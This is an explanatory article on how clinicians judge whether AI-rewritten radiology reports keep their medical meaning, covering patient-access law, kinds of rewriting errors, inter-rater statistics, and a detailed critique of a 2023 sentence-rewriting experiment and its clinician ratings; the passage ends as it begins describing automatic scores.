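# How clinicians judge whether AI-rewritten medical reports keep their meaning

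## Why medical reports are rewritten and what a rewrite can change

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, writes a radiology report to record what an X-ray, CT, MRI or ultrasound examination shows. Large language models (LLMs), the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rewrite the report in seconds, in plain language for a patient or in a different layout for a hospital. The rewrite helps only if it keeps the medical content. To check this, researchers have asked clinicians to compare original reports with the AI-written versions and mark what changed.

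### The report and its readers

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, last revised in 2025, suggests a standard order for a report: details of the patient and the examination, relevant clinical information, the body of the report, and an impression. Most of the medical content is in the findings, the part of the body that describes what the radiologist saw, and in the impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion. A patient guide from the US radiology societies, *All About Your Radiology Report* (2024), includes a sample report for an abdominal CT scan. Its findings run to eleven lines, from the lung bases to the bones, and its impression has three points. One point is that small spots on the kidneys are probably harmless cysts and need no further tests. A rewrite could easily drop "probably" or "no further tests",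 which carry much of that sentence's value.

Radiologists write reports for the clinician who ordered the scan. A companion guide, *Talking to your doctor about your radiology report* (2026), tells patients this bluntly and warns that they may see the report before their doctor does.

In the United States the main reason is the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which prohibits "information blocking", or practices that interfere with access to electronic health information. The detailed rules took effect on April 5, 2021, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The federal guidance *Are actors (for example, health care providers) expected to release test results* (2021) says that providers don't have to release results unasked, but that a delay after a patient requests them may count as information blocking. Medical papers tend to describe the Act more broadly, as a mandate to release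 results immediately. For a hospital whose patients log in to an online portal, the safest course is to release everything at once. The Mayo Clinic began doing so on January 15, 2022, ending a 36-hour delay. *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act* (Pollock, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) found that the clinic's outpatients then opened their reports a median of 1.1 hours after release, down from 4.9. These figures come from one institution and include only patients who looked within 24 hours.

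Some states have instead slowed the release of certain results. Since September 2025, Texas has required a 72-hour wait before the electronic release of a radiology report that is reasonably likely to show cancer, according to *The rise and withdrawal of the requestor preferences exception*, a briefing by the law firm Reed Smith. Federal policy still favors faster access. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reported that a rule issued in November 2026 cuts the time limit for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, with compliance due in mid-2027.

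Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026) note in *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* that patients in the UK and the EU have a legal right to their records under the General Data Protection Regulation, and that UK patients can read their radiology reports on the NHS App. The EU is adding cross-border access, and all member states are due to exchange medical images, laboratory results and hospital discharge reports by March 2031, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation*.

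Patients can now see their medical reports, but many struggle to understand them. Alabed and colleagues cite figures that 40% of UK adults struggle with health content and that the average reading age is about nine. They also point out that radiologists rarely have time to write a second version of each report for the patient. This has led to interest in using software to rewrite reports, and patients rate the rewritten versions as easier to understand.

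### Kinds of rewriting

The smallest kind of rewrite clarifies a single sentence. In *Nothing Abnormal*, He, Yan and colleagues (2023) give the example "Unremarkable bony structure", which becomes "Normal bony structure" in their preferred version. The two phrases mean the same thing to a radiologist, but "unremarkable" may well leave a patient wondering if there is a problem. The aim is to make clear whether anything is wrong, with as few edits as possible and without adding a new interpretation.

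Simplifying a whole report lets the software change much more of the text. Alabed and colleagues observe that LLMs add definitions, explanations and analogies as well as replacing hard words with easy ones, and the result is often longer than the original. This makes checking harder, because some of the new text, such as a sentence explaining what a gallbladder does, makes no new claim about the patient. A hallucination, by contrast, is a medical claim in the output that the source report (the radiologist's original text) does not support. The two can be hard to tell apart. When a report does not mention an organ that the scan covered, the radiologist usually saw no problem there, and only three of the six national and international guidelines compared in *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* recommend reporting normal findings at all. If the rewrite of such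 a report tells the patient that "your spleen is normal", it adds a statement that the radiologist probably agreed with but did not write.

Clinicians also want rewrites, but of a different kind. In a 2018 survey of referring physicians, *Radiology report*, 67.1% preferred reports in ordered sections and 17.1% preferred free text. An AI system can convert free text into a structured template. One recent example is the template for cancer scans in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (2026), which arranges findings by organ system and uses brief words such as "normal" where nothing is wrong. A system can also rewrite a report in the style of another hospital or radiologist. These rewrites keep the technical vocabulary. The risk is that the software drops statements when moving them to new sections, or fills in part of the template without any basis in the source.

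Generating a report from an image is a separate task. The software has to detect disease itself, so it can make errors in detecting disease as well as in wording. A rewriting system receives only text, and everything it can properly state about the patient is already in the original report. This makes its errors easier to define as differences in meaning between the original and the rewrite.

### Six ways to spoil one sentence

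An invented chest report might read, "Small left pleural effusion, possibly infectious." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall. A good plain version would be "There is a small amount of fluid around your left lung. An infection might be the cause." Fidelity is how well a rewrite keeps the medical content of its source, and this version has high fidelity. Each version in the table below has one error.

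| Error | Rewrite | What a reader might wrongly do |
|---|---|---|
| Added disease (hallucination) | "There is a small amount of fluid around your left lung, perhaps from an infection, and your heart is enlarged." | Worry about heart failure, or order heart tests that nobody needs |
| Omission | "There is a small amount of fluid around your left lung." | Stay at home with a fever, seeing no link between it and the scan |
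| Changed severity (severity shift) | "There is a large amount of fluid around your left lung. An infection might be the cause." | Rush to an emergency department, or prepare to drain the fluid |
| Changed certainty (certainty shift) | "An infection has caused a small amount of fluid around your left lung." | Start antibiotics and stop looking for other causes, such as heart failure or cancer |
| Changed side | "There is a small amount of fluid around your right lung. An infection might be the cause." | Examine the wrong side, or take the fluid on the next scan for a new problem |
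| Garbled output | "Small fluid left the lung possibly of infectious." | Conclude that the fluid has gone, or give up on the text |

Only the last of these looks wrong to a reader. The others read fluently, so a patient who has only the rewrite cannot detect them. Omissions are especially hard to spot because there is no odd word to notice, and even a clinician has to check the rewrite against each item in the source to find them.

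He and colleagues gave their reviewers a strict rule for this kind of comparison. A rewrite had to match its source in the type of abnormality, the body part, the severity, the acuteness (whether the problem is sudden or long-standing) and the certainty. It failed if there was a single mismatch, even one as slight as adding "left" to a sentence about clear lungs. It also failed if it had serious grammatical errors, whatever its content.

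This strict rule measures faithfulness well, but it is a poor measure of danger because it counts all omissions alike. If a rewrite of the sample CT report left out a surgically removed gallbladder, the patient's care would rarely be affected, but leaving out a suspected tumour could lead to the patient's death. Many researchers therefore also count clinically significant errors, roughly those that could change diagnosis, treatment or follow-up. They use different criteria for what is clinically significant, so two studies with the same headline error rate may have counted different things.

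### Checking against the source or against a reference

A reviewer can check a rewrite against the source report to see whether the source supports everything in the rewrite and whether the rewrite includes everything important in the source. Unsupported content is a hallucination or a distortion, and missing important content is an omission.

Image-to-text systems have no source text, so evaluators compare their output with a reference report that a human wrote separately about the same images. Evaluators can judge rewrites the same way if somebody has written a reference for them. But two competent people describe the same scan differently. If one writes "possibly" about an infection in the source report and the other writes "likely" in the reference, a faithful rewrite of the source will differ from the reference even though nobody made an error.

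An automatic metric is a computed score meant to substitute for a clinician's judgment. The simplest metrics count the words a rewrite shares with a reference text. Suppose the reference is "Small left pleural effusion, possibly infectious." The rewrite "Small right pleural effusion, possibly infectious" shares five words with it but puts the fluid on the wrong side. "There is a little fluid around your left lung, perhaps from an infection" is correct but shares only the word "left". A pure word count would therefore rank the dangerous sentence far above the correct one. More elaborate metrics compare meanings or extracted diagnoses, but experiments have to test how well their scores match clinicians' judgments.

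Neither comparison shows that the report is true. Radiologists make mistakes, and in its document the American College of Radiology asks that final reports be proofread and gives advice on alerting the treating doctor when a later review finds a significant discrepancy. If the fluid was on the right and the radiologist dictated "left", a faithful rewrite has "left" as well and passes every check against its source. A rewrite with "right" would be correct but fail the check, and only someone who goes back to the images could tell.

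### Measuring agreement

Reviewers disagree with each other, and metrics disagree with reviewers. Four statistics describe by how much.

Cohen's kappa applies to two raters who sort the same items into categories, and it corrects for luck. Say two radiologists each read 100 rewrites and mark them "faithful" or "unfaithful". Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they split on the other 10, with each radiologist the lone objector in 5 cases. They agree on 90%, which sounds excellent. But each of them passed 90 rewrites out of 100, and two people who handed out passes at that rate blindly would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

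kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each radiologist had passed only half of the rewrites, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Most rewrites are acceptable, so raters can agree nearly all the time and still get a modest kappa. He and colleagues had annotators repeat their labelling of the original sentences until kappa reached at least 0.8. Other researchers report agreement in words. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Alabed and colleagues found substantial agreement among assessors in six studies of simplified reports and only fair or moderate agreement in two.

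Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement between raters, and it works with more than two raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can count small disagreements less than large ones, so two doctors who grade an error 3 and 4 disagree less than two who grade it 1 and 4. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than expected by chance.

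Pearson's r compares two columns of numbers, such as a metric's scores and radiologists' error counts for the same reports. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the paired values follow a straight line. If higher scores mean better reports, scores should fall as errors rise, so a good metric may have an r near −1, although researchers often flip the sign. A high r does not require matching values. If one radiologist finds exactly two more errors than a colleague in every report, r is 1 even though their counts never match.

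Kendall's tau measures only how well the metric and the radiologist agree on the order of the reports. It is the number of pairs of reports they rank in the same order minus the number they rank in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four reports make six pairs, so if the metric matches the radiologist on five and reverses one, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Ties are common when most reports have no errors or just one, and statisticians usually handle them with a corrected version, tau-b.

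## The 2023 sentence experiment: how radiology sentences were rewritten and judged

In 2023 He and colleagues, a team of computer scientists and doctors in San Diego, had radiology experts check AI rewrites of single sentences from medical reports. To the team's knowledge, theirs was the first AI system to address the confusion that ambiguous reports cause patients. Its text generator is tiny by current standards, with 306 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Any current chatbot writes better English, but the experiment is still worth studying because the team wrote down what a rewrite may and may not change and had experts judge rewrites by that standard.

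The system receives a sentence that leaves a patient unsure whether anything is abnormal. It has to make the answer explicit with few edits and without implying anything new, and these requirements can conflict. If a radiologist writes "unremarkable", changing the word to "normal" adds nothing, because that is what radiologists mean by it. Other sentences do not contain the answer, so the system can make them explicit only by adding information.

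### Why a sentence confuses patients

People without medical training marked the sentences they found ambiguous, and the team's medical members sorted the causes into jargon, contradictions and grammatical errors.

Jargon here means everyday words with a special meaning in radiology. For example, a radiologist who calls a passage in the spine "patent" means that it is open, but a patient may think of "obvious", or of inventions. To measure how often such words mislead, Gotlieb, Praska and colleagues (2022) surveyed 215 adults at the Minnesota State Fair for *Accuracy in Patient Understanding of Common Medical Phrases*. About 80% knew that an "unremarkable" chest X-ray was good news, but only 41% knew that a "grossly intact" neurological exam was good news, and only 21% knew that "impressive" X-ray findings are generally bad news. Nearly two thirds of the respondents had at least a bachelor's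 degree, and those with a graduate degree did better on "unremarkable", so the wider public probably finds that word harder than the survey suggests.

The team does not count technical terms such as "granuloma" or "pleural effusion" as ambiguous, because the medical literature defines them clearly. A rewrite can therefore be unambiguous by this definition and still mean nothing to the patient. Just 9% of the fairgoers knew that "febrile" means having a fever, and *Effect of a Clear Communication Training on Medical Residents' Use of Jargon* cites research showing that patients misunderstand even "fracture" and "benign", sometimes while reporting that they know the word. The narrow definition does make fidelity easier, though, because a system that leaves disease names alone has fewer chances to replace one disease with another.

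The team's example of a contradiction is "The lung volumes are low normal." A radiologist means that the volumes are near the bottom of the normal range, but to a patient, "low" and "normal" seem to contradict each other. The preferred rewrite is "The lung volumes are in the lower half of the normal limit." This is slightly inaccurate, because the lower half includes volumes just below the middle. A strict reviewer could call that a change in severity.

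The example for grammatical errors is "Cardiomegaly and hiatal hernia without an acute abnormality identified." The radiologist is reporting an enlarged heart and a stomach that bulges up through the diaphragm, but no sign of an acute problem. A patient could think the last few words negate the two findings. The preferred version puts a full stop after "hernia", which separates the two findings from the rest, although the words that follow are no longer a proper sentence.

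Clearly stated uncertainty does not count as ambiguity under the team's rules. If a radiologist writes that a shadow "may represent pneumonia", the patient remains in doubt, but the wording accurately reflects the radiologist's own doubt. A system that removed the uncertainty would make the sentence clearer but less accurate. This risk remains with better software. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed diagnostic uncertainty among the dangers of simplifying reports with LLMs.

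### The sentences and their labels

The team prepared two datasets. OpenI-Annotated has 15,023 sentences from chest X-ray reports collected in Indiana, of which 988 (7%) are ambiguous and 6,111 abnormal. The software that removed patients' identities from these reports also blanked out many harmless medical words, so the doctors filled the gaps from their own knowledge. VA-Annotated has 5,180 sentences from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, of which 1,461 (28%) are ambiguous and 2,358 abnormal. They cover 35 body parts and eight types of examination, including X-ray and CT. The team used 70% of the sentences in each dataset for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

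Each sentence went through up to three rounds of labelling. The medical team first set aside sentences with no diagnostic content, such as notes on how the images were taken. It then labelled the rest normal or abnormal, while non-experts labelled them ambiguous or clear. This split is sensible because doctors know what the sentences mean and laypeople can tell which ones are confusing.

After repeated labelling brought Cohen's kappa to 0.8, doctors settled the remaining disagreements. Because the labelling was repeated, this kappa shows that the final labels are consistent but not how far the annotators agreed at the start. The ambiguity labels changed later, when the medical team examined and labelled the ambiguous sentences again for a follow-up dataset described in *MedEval* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

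Some of the rules for "abnormal" are debatable:

| What the sentence reports | Label |
|---|---|
| A condition that has healed or resolved | Normal |
| A condition that has improved, even significantly | Abnormal |
| A pacemaker, catheter or stent, even in the right position | Abnormal |
| The shadow of a nipple, a breast implant or the windpipe | Abnormal |
| Only a limitation of the exam, such as a patient who did not breathe in fully | Abnormal, unless the sentence clearly states a normal result |
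| A recommendation for a follow-up exam | Abnormal |
| An "unchanged" body part, with no condition named | Abnormal |

Labeling improved pneumonia "abnormal" is easy to defend because the patient still has pneumonia. Giving a working pacemaker the same label is harder to defend, since a patient who asks whether anything is wrong should hear "no". These choices matter more because the rewriting system uses the labels as targets, not just to sort sentences, so a questionable "abnormal" label leads the system to make the sentence sound worse.

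The last row of the table is the most troublesome. Whether an unchanged aorta is good news depends on what the previous scan showed, and the labelling guide calls such cases context dependent. *MedEval* includes a sentence that says, in essence, that the aorta appears unchanged, and its label is "abnormal". A rewrite that made this label explicit would complete the system's task but break the ban on new implications, because it would tell the patient that the aorta is abnormal, which the radiologist may never have meant.

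### Grouping sentences by disease

Researchers usually train a rewriting system on pairs of sentences, one ambiguous and one clear. Radiologists would have had to write those pairs by hand, so the team used a method that doesn't need them. The system learns how radiologists write, and a separate mechanism then steers each rewrite towards the sentence's label, "normal" or "abnormal".

Steering of this kind can invent diseases, as He and colleagues explain with the example of a patient who has too much fluid in the lungs. The software can make that sentence "more abnormal" by adding a second problem, such as air where it should not be, or by replacing the lung disease with a heart disease. Both changes are hallucinations, but they make a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories, more likely to label the sentence "abnormal". The label has only two values, so any disease counts as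 abnormal.

The team addressed this with an extra round of training called contrastive pretraining, which teaches the model to group sentences about the same disease. They started with BART, a general language model that reads a whole sentence and writes a new one. For the chest experiment, they trained it further on 1,129,478 sentences from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-ray reports. CheXbert, an automatic labeller, had sorted these into 14 categories, such as pneumonia, fracture and "no finding". The team kept only sentences with at most one disease.

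Inside the model, each sentence becomes a long list of numbers, written H. The similarity of sentences i and j is

s(i, j) = H(i) · H(j) / τ

The dot means that the software multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The constant τ, called the temperature, is 0.07. Dividing by such a small number magnifies the differences between similar and dissimilar pairs. The model processes sentences in batches of 256, and the contrastive loss for sentence i is

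L(i) = −(1/n) × log [ sum of exp(s(i, j)) over the n sentences with the same label as i / sum of exp(s(i, j)) over the whole batch ]

The fraction in square brackets is the share of the total similarity that falls on sentences with the same disease label. If n is 2 and the same-label sentences have 80% of the total, the loss is −½ × log 0.8, or 0.11. If they have only 20%, it is 0.80. Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, which it can do by moving same-label sentences closer together and the others further away. The factor 1/n makes each sentence in a large group count for less, which keeps the biggest category from dominating.

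A second loss keeps the model fluent. The software hides some words in a sentence, and the model has to restore the original:

L(BART) = −sum of log p(word t | the words before t, the damaged sentence)

The second loss is low when the model gives each correct word a high probability, so it trains the model to write like a radiologist. The total loss is a weighted sum of this loss and the contrastive loss, each with a weight of 1. The contrastive loss groups the model's representations of sentences by disease. The team hoped that a small change to the representation of a sentence about fluid would then produce another sentence about fluid, because its nearest neighbours would all describe the same disease.

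The protection has gaps because the labels name only a disease. "Small left pleural effusion" and "large right pleural effusion" have the same label, so the contrastive loss pulls them together, although the difference would matter a great deal to a patient or a surgeon. Only the reconstruction loss encourages the model to preserve differences in side and size.

The categories are also very uneven. "No finding" accounts for 77% of the sentences, and pneumonia for 1,365 of more than a million. If batches are random, only about one in 25 contains two pneumonia sentences, so the model has few chances to learn that they belong to the same category.

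The team had no labeller for the VA experiment because CheXbert only handles chest reports. As a substitute for disease labels, the team used a clustering program to divide the sentences into 14 groups based on how RadBERT, another model trained on radiology text, represented them. But 14 groups are too few to separate the diseases of 35 body parts, and some groups may reflect the body part or writing style more than the disease.

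### Masking words and steering the rewrite

He and colleagues illustrate the rewriting with the sentence "Lung is grossly clear." Radiologists use "grossly" to mean "as far as one can see at this level of detail". The software masks the words that received the most weight in the decision of a classifier trained on the ambiguity labels. Here it masks "grossly", leaving "Lung is … clear". Changing only a few words is meant to keep edits minimal. The technique suits jargon, where a single word causes the ambiguity, better than a missing full stop, where there is no word to mask.

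The generator then writes the sentence out again, one word at a time. At each step a second classifier estimates the probability that the text fits the known label, here "normal". The software works out which small change to the generator's internal numbers would raise that probability most, makes the change, and has the generator choose the word again. In symbols, the word at step t should be

x(t) = argmax p(y | x(t))

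where y is the label and "argmax" means the choice that gives the highest probability. A good result would be "Lung is clear."

The doctors who annotated the data supplied the label y, which marks an ambiguous sentence as good or bad news. The system therefore never has to work this out, which is arguably the hardest part of the task. To use the system on new reports, a hospital would need a doctor or another classifier to label every ambiguous sentence. A wrong label would push the rewrite towards the opposite of what the radiologist meant.

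Most of this method comes from *Detect and Perturb* (He, Majumder and McAuley, 2021), which rewrote graduate school reference letters so that they no longer revealed the applicant's gender or nationality. Its system, DEPEN, masked revealing words and then steered the new text until a classifier could do no better than guess. In one example, "this lovely girl" became "this young student". The medical version instead steers the text towards one label. *Detect and Perturb* warned that such a system might subtly alter a sentence's meaning, and advised that someone check its output. The medical paper repeats the warning and asks for expert auditing. A subtle change matters more in a medical report, where it could lead to the wrong treatment.

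### Four systems for comparison

The simplest competing method was a dictionary that replaces difficult terms with easier ones. It follows *Text Simplification Using Consumer Health Vocabulary to Generate Patient-Centered Radiology Reporting* (Qenam, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which tested a public vocabulary of patient-friendly medical terms on 31 radiology reports. The vocabulary covered 695 of the 792 terms examined, but for 73% of the covered terms, the "friendly" version was the same word or a close variant. In one case, the vocabulary replaced "free fluid" with the less familiar "effusion". Unlike a text generator, a dictionary cannot drift from one disease to another, but a bad entry causes the same mistake every time. For example, the San Diego team's dictionary replaces "collapse", which in a chest report usually refers to a lung, with "physiological shock", a dangerous failure of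 the circulation.

The Style Transformer learns to convert text from one style to another, here from ambiguous to clear, without paired examples. It learns to change the style and preserve the content at the same time, with no separate step to identify confusing words.

The other two comparison systems are partial versions of the team's system. PPLM steers the generator but has no masking or contrastive pretraining. DEPEN, which the team adapted from reference letters to medical reports, masks and steers but lacks the pretraining. If DEPEN keeps the meaning more often than PPLM, masking probably helps, and if the full system does better than DEPEN, the improvement comes from the pretraining.

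None of the competing systems in the experiment was a chatbot. Later the same year, *MedEval* gave the task to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Its method was a one-paragraph prompt that defined ambiguity and asked the model to be more explicit about the diagnosis but "maintain the main meaning of the original sentence". This requirement was looser than the original experiment's ban on new implications. Clinicians did not judge the chatbots' sentences, which were scored by automatic metrics against reference rewrites from the medical team.

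### The clinicians' pass/fail rule

Radiology experts reviewed rewrites from all five systems and made two decisions about each one. They first decided whether the rewrite was free of ambiguity, without comparing it to the source sentence, so a clear sentence about the wrong disease could pass. Experts are also not the ideal judges of what confuses a patient. Gotlieb and colleagues point out that clinicians may not recognise everyday words with a medical meaning as jargon. The reviewers did have the labelling guide, which names several such words, but patients would have been better judges.

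The other decision was about fidelity, under the strict rule that He and colleagues set out in an appendix. The five points that have to match are:

- the type of abnormality, so a fracture cannot become a dislocation
- the body part, so the right lung cannot become the left
- the severity, so "mild" cannot become "severe"
- the acuteness, so a chronic problem cannot become a new one
- the certainty, so "probably" cannot become "definitely"

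The five points in this list come from the team, but the examples are invented. A rewrite fails if it has even one mismatch or one serious grammatical error.

In the team's own example, rewriting "lungs are clear" as "left lungs are clear" counts as a failure. The rewrite is true, but it leaves out the right lung, and a careful reader might wonder why. The harm is probably a worried phone call. The reverse change could do more harm. If the radiologist wrote only that the left lung is clear and the rewrite reads "lungs are clear", the patient is told that the right lung is clear when no radiologist said so, and it might have a tumour. The rule counts each rewrite as one failure.

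This blunt test should be quick to apply, and two reviewers should usually agree, because they only have to compare the rewritten sentence with its source on five named points. They don't have to imagine what a patient or doctor might do with it. The grammar condition is sensible too, because a garbled sentence can contain the right disease and body part and still be useless to the reader.

A system that often makes harmless slips can score worse than one that occasionally invents a cancer. The grammar condition also makes low scores ambiguous, since a system may distort findings or merely write badly. Researchers later introduced graded scales of risk to deal with this. The five points also leave out some content. If a rewrite changes the recommended time until the next scan from six months to a year, the abnormality, body part, severity, acuteness and certainty can all still match.

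It is unclear how strictly the reviewers applied the rule. In the main text of the paper, a rewrite fails if there are "any significant changes from the original findings" or if the English is not proper. Most people would hardly consider an extra "left" a significant change. The five points and the lung example appear only in the appendix, which is missing from the conference proceedings version. Someone who reads only that version would think the test was more lenient.

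The reviewers also saw the abnormality label next to each rewrite. They needed some help, because the source sentences were chosen for their ambiguity and a reviewer has to know which reading is correct. But the label may have drawn their attention to whether the finding was normal or abnormal and away from the details. If the label is "abnormal" and the rewrite describes an abnormality, a tired reviewer could miss that it is a different abnormality from the one in the source. The questionable labels add to this problem, because a reviewer who sees "abnormal" beside a rewrite about an unchanged aorta has a reason to accept a claim that the source never made.

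He and colleagues do not report how many experts reviewed the rewrites, how many sentences they rated, how well they agreed, or whether they knew which system had produced each rewrite. The kappa of 0.8 applies to the labels on the original sentences, not to this review. *MedEval* describes a medical team of four, including two senior radiologists, and a kappa of 0.85, but those figures are for the labelling of the later dataset.

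The margin of error depends on how many sentences the reviewers rated. If they rated every ambiguous sentence in the test portions, and those portions contained a proportional share of the ambiguous sentences, they rated about 200 chest sentences and 290 VA sentences. A 90% pass rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way with 200 sentences, and about 8 points with 50. With a sample of 50, a fairly large gap between two systems could be due to chance.

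## The 2023 sentence experiment: the errors, and how automatic scores compared with clinicians

He and colleagues published six source sentences with all five systems' rewrites of each, 30 in all. These examples show that some errors are much more dangerous than others, a difference that a pass rate doesn't measure. They don't show how common each kind of error was, because the team picked them to illustrate its own system's strengths.

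### Errors in the published rewrites

The clearest hallucination came from DEPEN, the version of the system without contrastive pretraining. It rewrote a broken sentence from a chest report, "is not diffuse interstitial prominence which has chronic appearance," as "is also chronic diffuse interstitial lung disease which has chronic appearance." Interstitial prominence means only that the tissue around the lung's air sacs stands out more than usual on the X-ray. Interstitial lung disease is a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs, some of them fatal. Prominent markings can raise suspicion of it, but fluid from a failing heart can also cause them, and the radiologist had named no disease. PPLM made a similar mistake when it changed "patchy changes" to "Fibrotic changes". Fibrosis is scarring and usually permanent, whereas patchy changes in a lung may be an infection that clears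 up in weeks.

A radiologist wrote that the lymph nodes in the middle of the chest and at the roots of the lungs were "less prominent than previously", which suggests that they had shrunk but were still noticeable. Style Transformer's rewrite said that the nodes "are clear". A patient with lymphoma could easily think this meant the cancer had gone. This is arguably the most dangerous of the 30 rewrites, because it is fluent and reassuring, which gives readers little reason to question it. DEPEN's version of the same sentence begins with "more prominence", the opposite of the source, but then becomes nonsense that nobody would act on.

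The dictionary's errors are bad substitutions. It replaced "fat" with "palmitic acid", a fatty acid found in palm oil, producing "prominent mediastinum palmitic acid". It also wrote "lymph fluid nodes" and "smaller prominent", and replaced "collapse" with "physiological shock". These look absurd, but other errors are harder to notice. For example, it replaced "bony abnormalities" with "deformity of bone", although a bone with a tumour in it can have a normal shape. It also shortened "aortic atherosclerotic vascular calcification" to "aortic calcification", which drops the name of the disease.

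The rest of the bad rewrites are garbled. PPLM turned the interstitial sentence into a string of invented syllables ending in "tuboidubod". DEPEN fused two words into "diaphragmclerotic", and Style Transformer reduced the sentence about patchy changes to "grossly, levels, bilateral." Readers of these rewrites lose the finding but are unlikely to believe anything false.

Six of the 30 rewrites have no error because the system copied the source word for word. All four competing systems did this with "both neural foramina are patent", a sentence about the openings through which nerves leave the spine.

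### The rewrites offered as successes

He and colleagues present all six of the full system's rewrites as improvements, but the rewrites do less well under their own rule, which requires a match in abnormality, body part, severity, acuteness and certainty.

| Source | Full system's rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "both neural foramina are patent" | "both neural foramina are open" | Nothing |
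| lymph nodes "less prominent than previously" | "slightly smaller than before" | Adds a degree of change |
| "patchy changes are sene bilateral" | "the changes are seen bilateral" | Drops the pattern |
| "normal cardiac contour with atherosclerotic changes throughout the aorta" | "The cardiac contour shows atherosclerotic changes throughout the aorta" | Drops the normal heart outline and ties the disease to it |
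| "maybe secondary to prominent mediastinal fat or tortuous" | "maybe due to the mediastinal fat or tortuous" | Drops the extent |
| "is not diffuse interstitial prominence" | "is a diffuse interstitial abnormality" | Removes "not" |

Only "open" is clearly acceptable. The change to the heart sentence is the most obvious failure. The source reports a normal heart outline and, separately, diseased walls in the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart. The rewrite omits the normal finding and describes the disease as visible in the heart's outline. A doctor would probably work out what the radiologist meant, but a patient might conclude that the heart itself is diseased. Separate sentences for the heart and the aorta would have avoided this.

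The word "slightly" could matter too. Doctors use the size of lymph nodes to judge whether a cancer treatment is working, and the source leaves unclear whether the nodes shrank a little or a lot. If they shrank a lot, the rewrite makes the treatment seem less effective than it was. The rewrite also drops the hint that the nodes are still prominent. But "less prominent" usually describes a modest change, and many radiologists might accept "slightly smaller" as a fair reading.

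The loss of "patchy" is harder to judge because the rule does not cover pattern. A reviewer could count pattern as part of the type of abnormality or ignore it. The word is more useful to a doctor than to a patient, since the pattern of a shadow helps to narrow down its cause. Dropping "prominent" from the sentence about fat is probably harmless, though everyone has fat in the middle of the chest and only an unusual amount would explain anything on an X-ray.

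Removing "not" may have corrected the source, which reads like a typing error for "there is now" or "there is noted". It makes little sense to describe the chronic appearance of something that is absent. But if the radiologist did mean "not", the rewrite adds an abnormality that the radiologist ruled out. Confirming this would require checking the rest of the report or asking the radiologist.

He and colleagues do not report how the reviewers judged these six sentences. At least two or three would fail if the rule were applied literally, yet the full system passed on fidelity in 92.1% of the chest cases and 80.8% of the VA cases. The reviewers may have used the looser standard in the main text, under which only "significant changes" count.

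### The clinicians' ratings

The table gives the percentage of rewrites that the radiology experts passed. The reviewers judged each rewrite for both clarity and faithfulness, but the paper does not report how many passed both. If 79.2% of rewrites are clear and 92.1% are faithful, between 71.3% and 79.2% are both. The lower limit is the case in which all of the unfaithful rewrites (7.9%) are clear.

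| System | Chest: clear | Chest: faithful | Chest: both | VA: clear | VA: faithful | VA: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.2 | 92.1 | 71.3–79.2 | 38.3 | 80.8 | 19.1–38.3 |
| Dictionary | 31.7 | 90.8 | 22.5–31.7 | 48.8 | 98.8 | 47.6–48.8 |
| DEPEN | 57.1 | 79.5 | 36.6–57.1 | 28.2 | 94.1 | 22.3–28.2 |
| PPLM | 37.6 | 62.4 | 0–37.6 | 33.3 | 57.5 | 0–33.3 |
| Style Transformer | 60.9 | 52.6 | 13.5–52.6 | 22.5 | 35.0 | 0–22.5 |

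The full system clearly won on the chest sentences, because its worst possible result for "both" is better than any competitor's best possible result. On the VA sentences, the dictionary won by the same test, and the full system may have produced a good rewrite less than a fifth of the time.

He et al. attribute the reversal to the dictionary's vocabulary. Medical experts find it easier to list jargon from medicine in general than from one specialty, and the dictionary covered 21.5% of the VA data and 17.3% of the chest data. That difference seems too small to explain much. It also matters that the full system's rate of clear rewrites halved.

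Contrastive pretraining was supposed to protect fidelity. Rewrites from the system that used it passed 12.6 percentage points more often than DEPEN's on the chest sentences, but 13.3 points less often on the VA sentences. The VA gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The dictionary's pass rate of 98.8% means the reviewers rated at least 80 of its rewrites, because one failure among fewer would give a lower rate. If they rated 80 from each system, the margin of error on the VA gap is about 10 points. The VA version of the pretraining used computer-made clusters instead of disease labels, which may have taught the model to treat different findings as interchangeable.

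DEPEN may also have scored well on fidelity because it changed less text. An unchanged sentence keeps all its medical content, so it passes on fidelity unless the radiologist's own grammar was seriously wrong. The dictionary changes nothing in sentences that contain none of its entries. Its 90.8% on the chest sentences therefore looks almost as good as the full system's 92.1%, although it made less than half as many sentences clear. Fidelity rates are comparable only between systems that change similar amounts of text.

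### Four automatic stand-ins

He and colleagues also scored the rewrites with software, which is much cheaper than asking radiologists. They used four scores.

The first score measures ambiguity. The team trained BERT, a language model that can be adapted to classify text, on the ambiguity labels, then compared its accuracy on the source sentences and on the rewrites. Assuming that all the sentences tested were ambiguous, as the task implies, the classifier flagged 85.5% of the chest sentences as ambiguous before the full system rewrote them and 35.9% afterwards. The score is the drop, 49.6 points, and a bigger drop is better.

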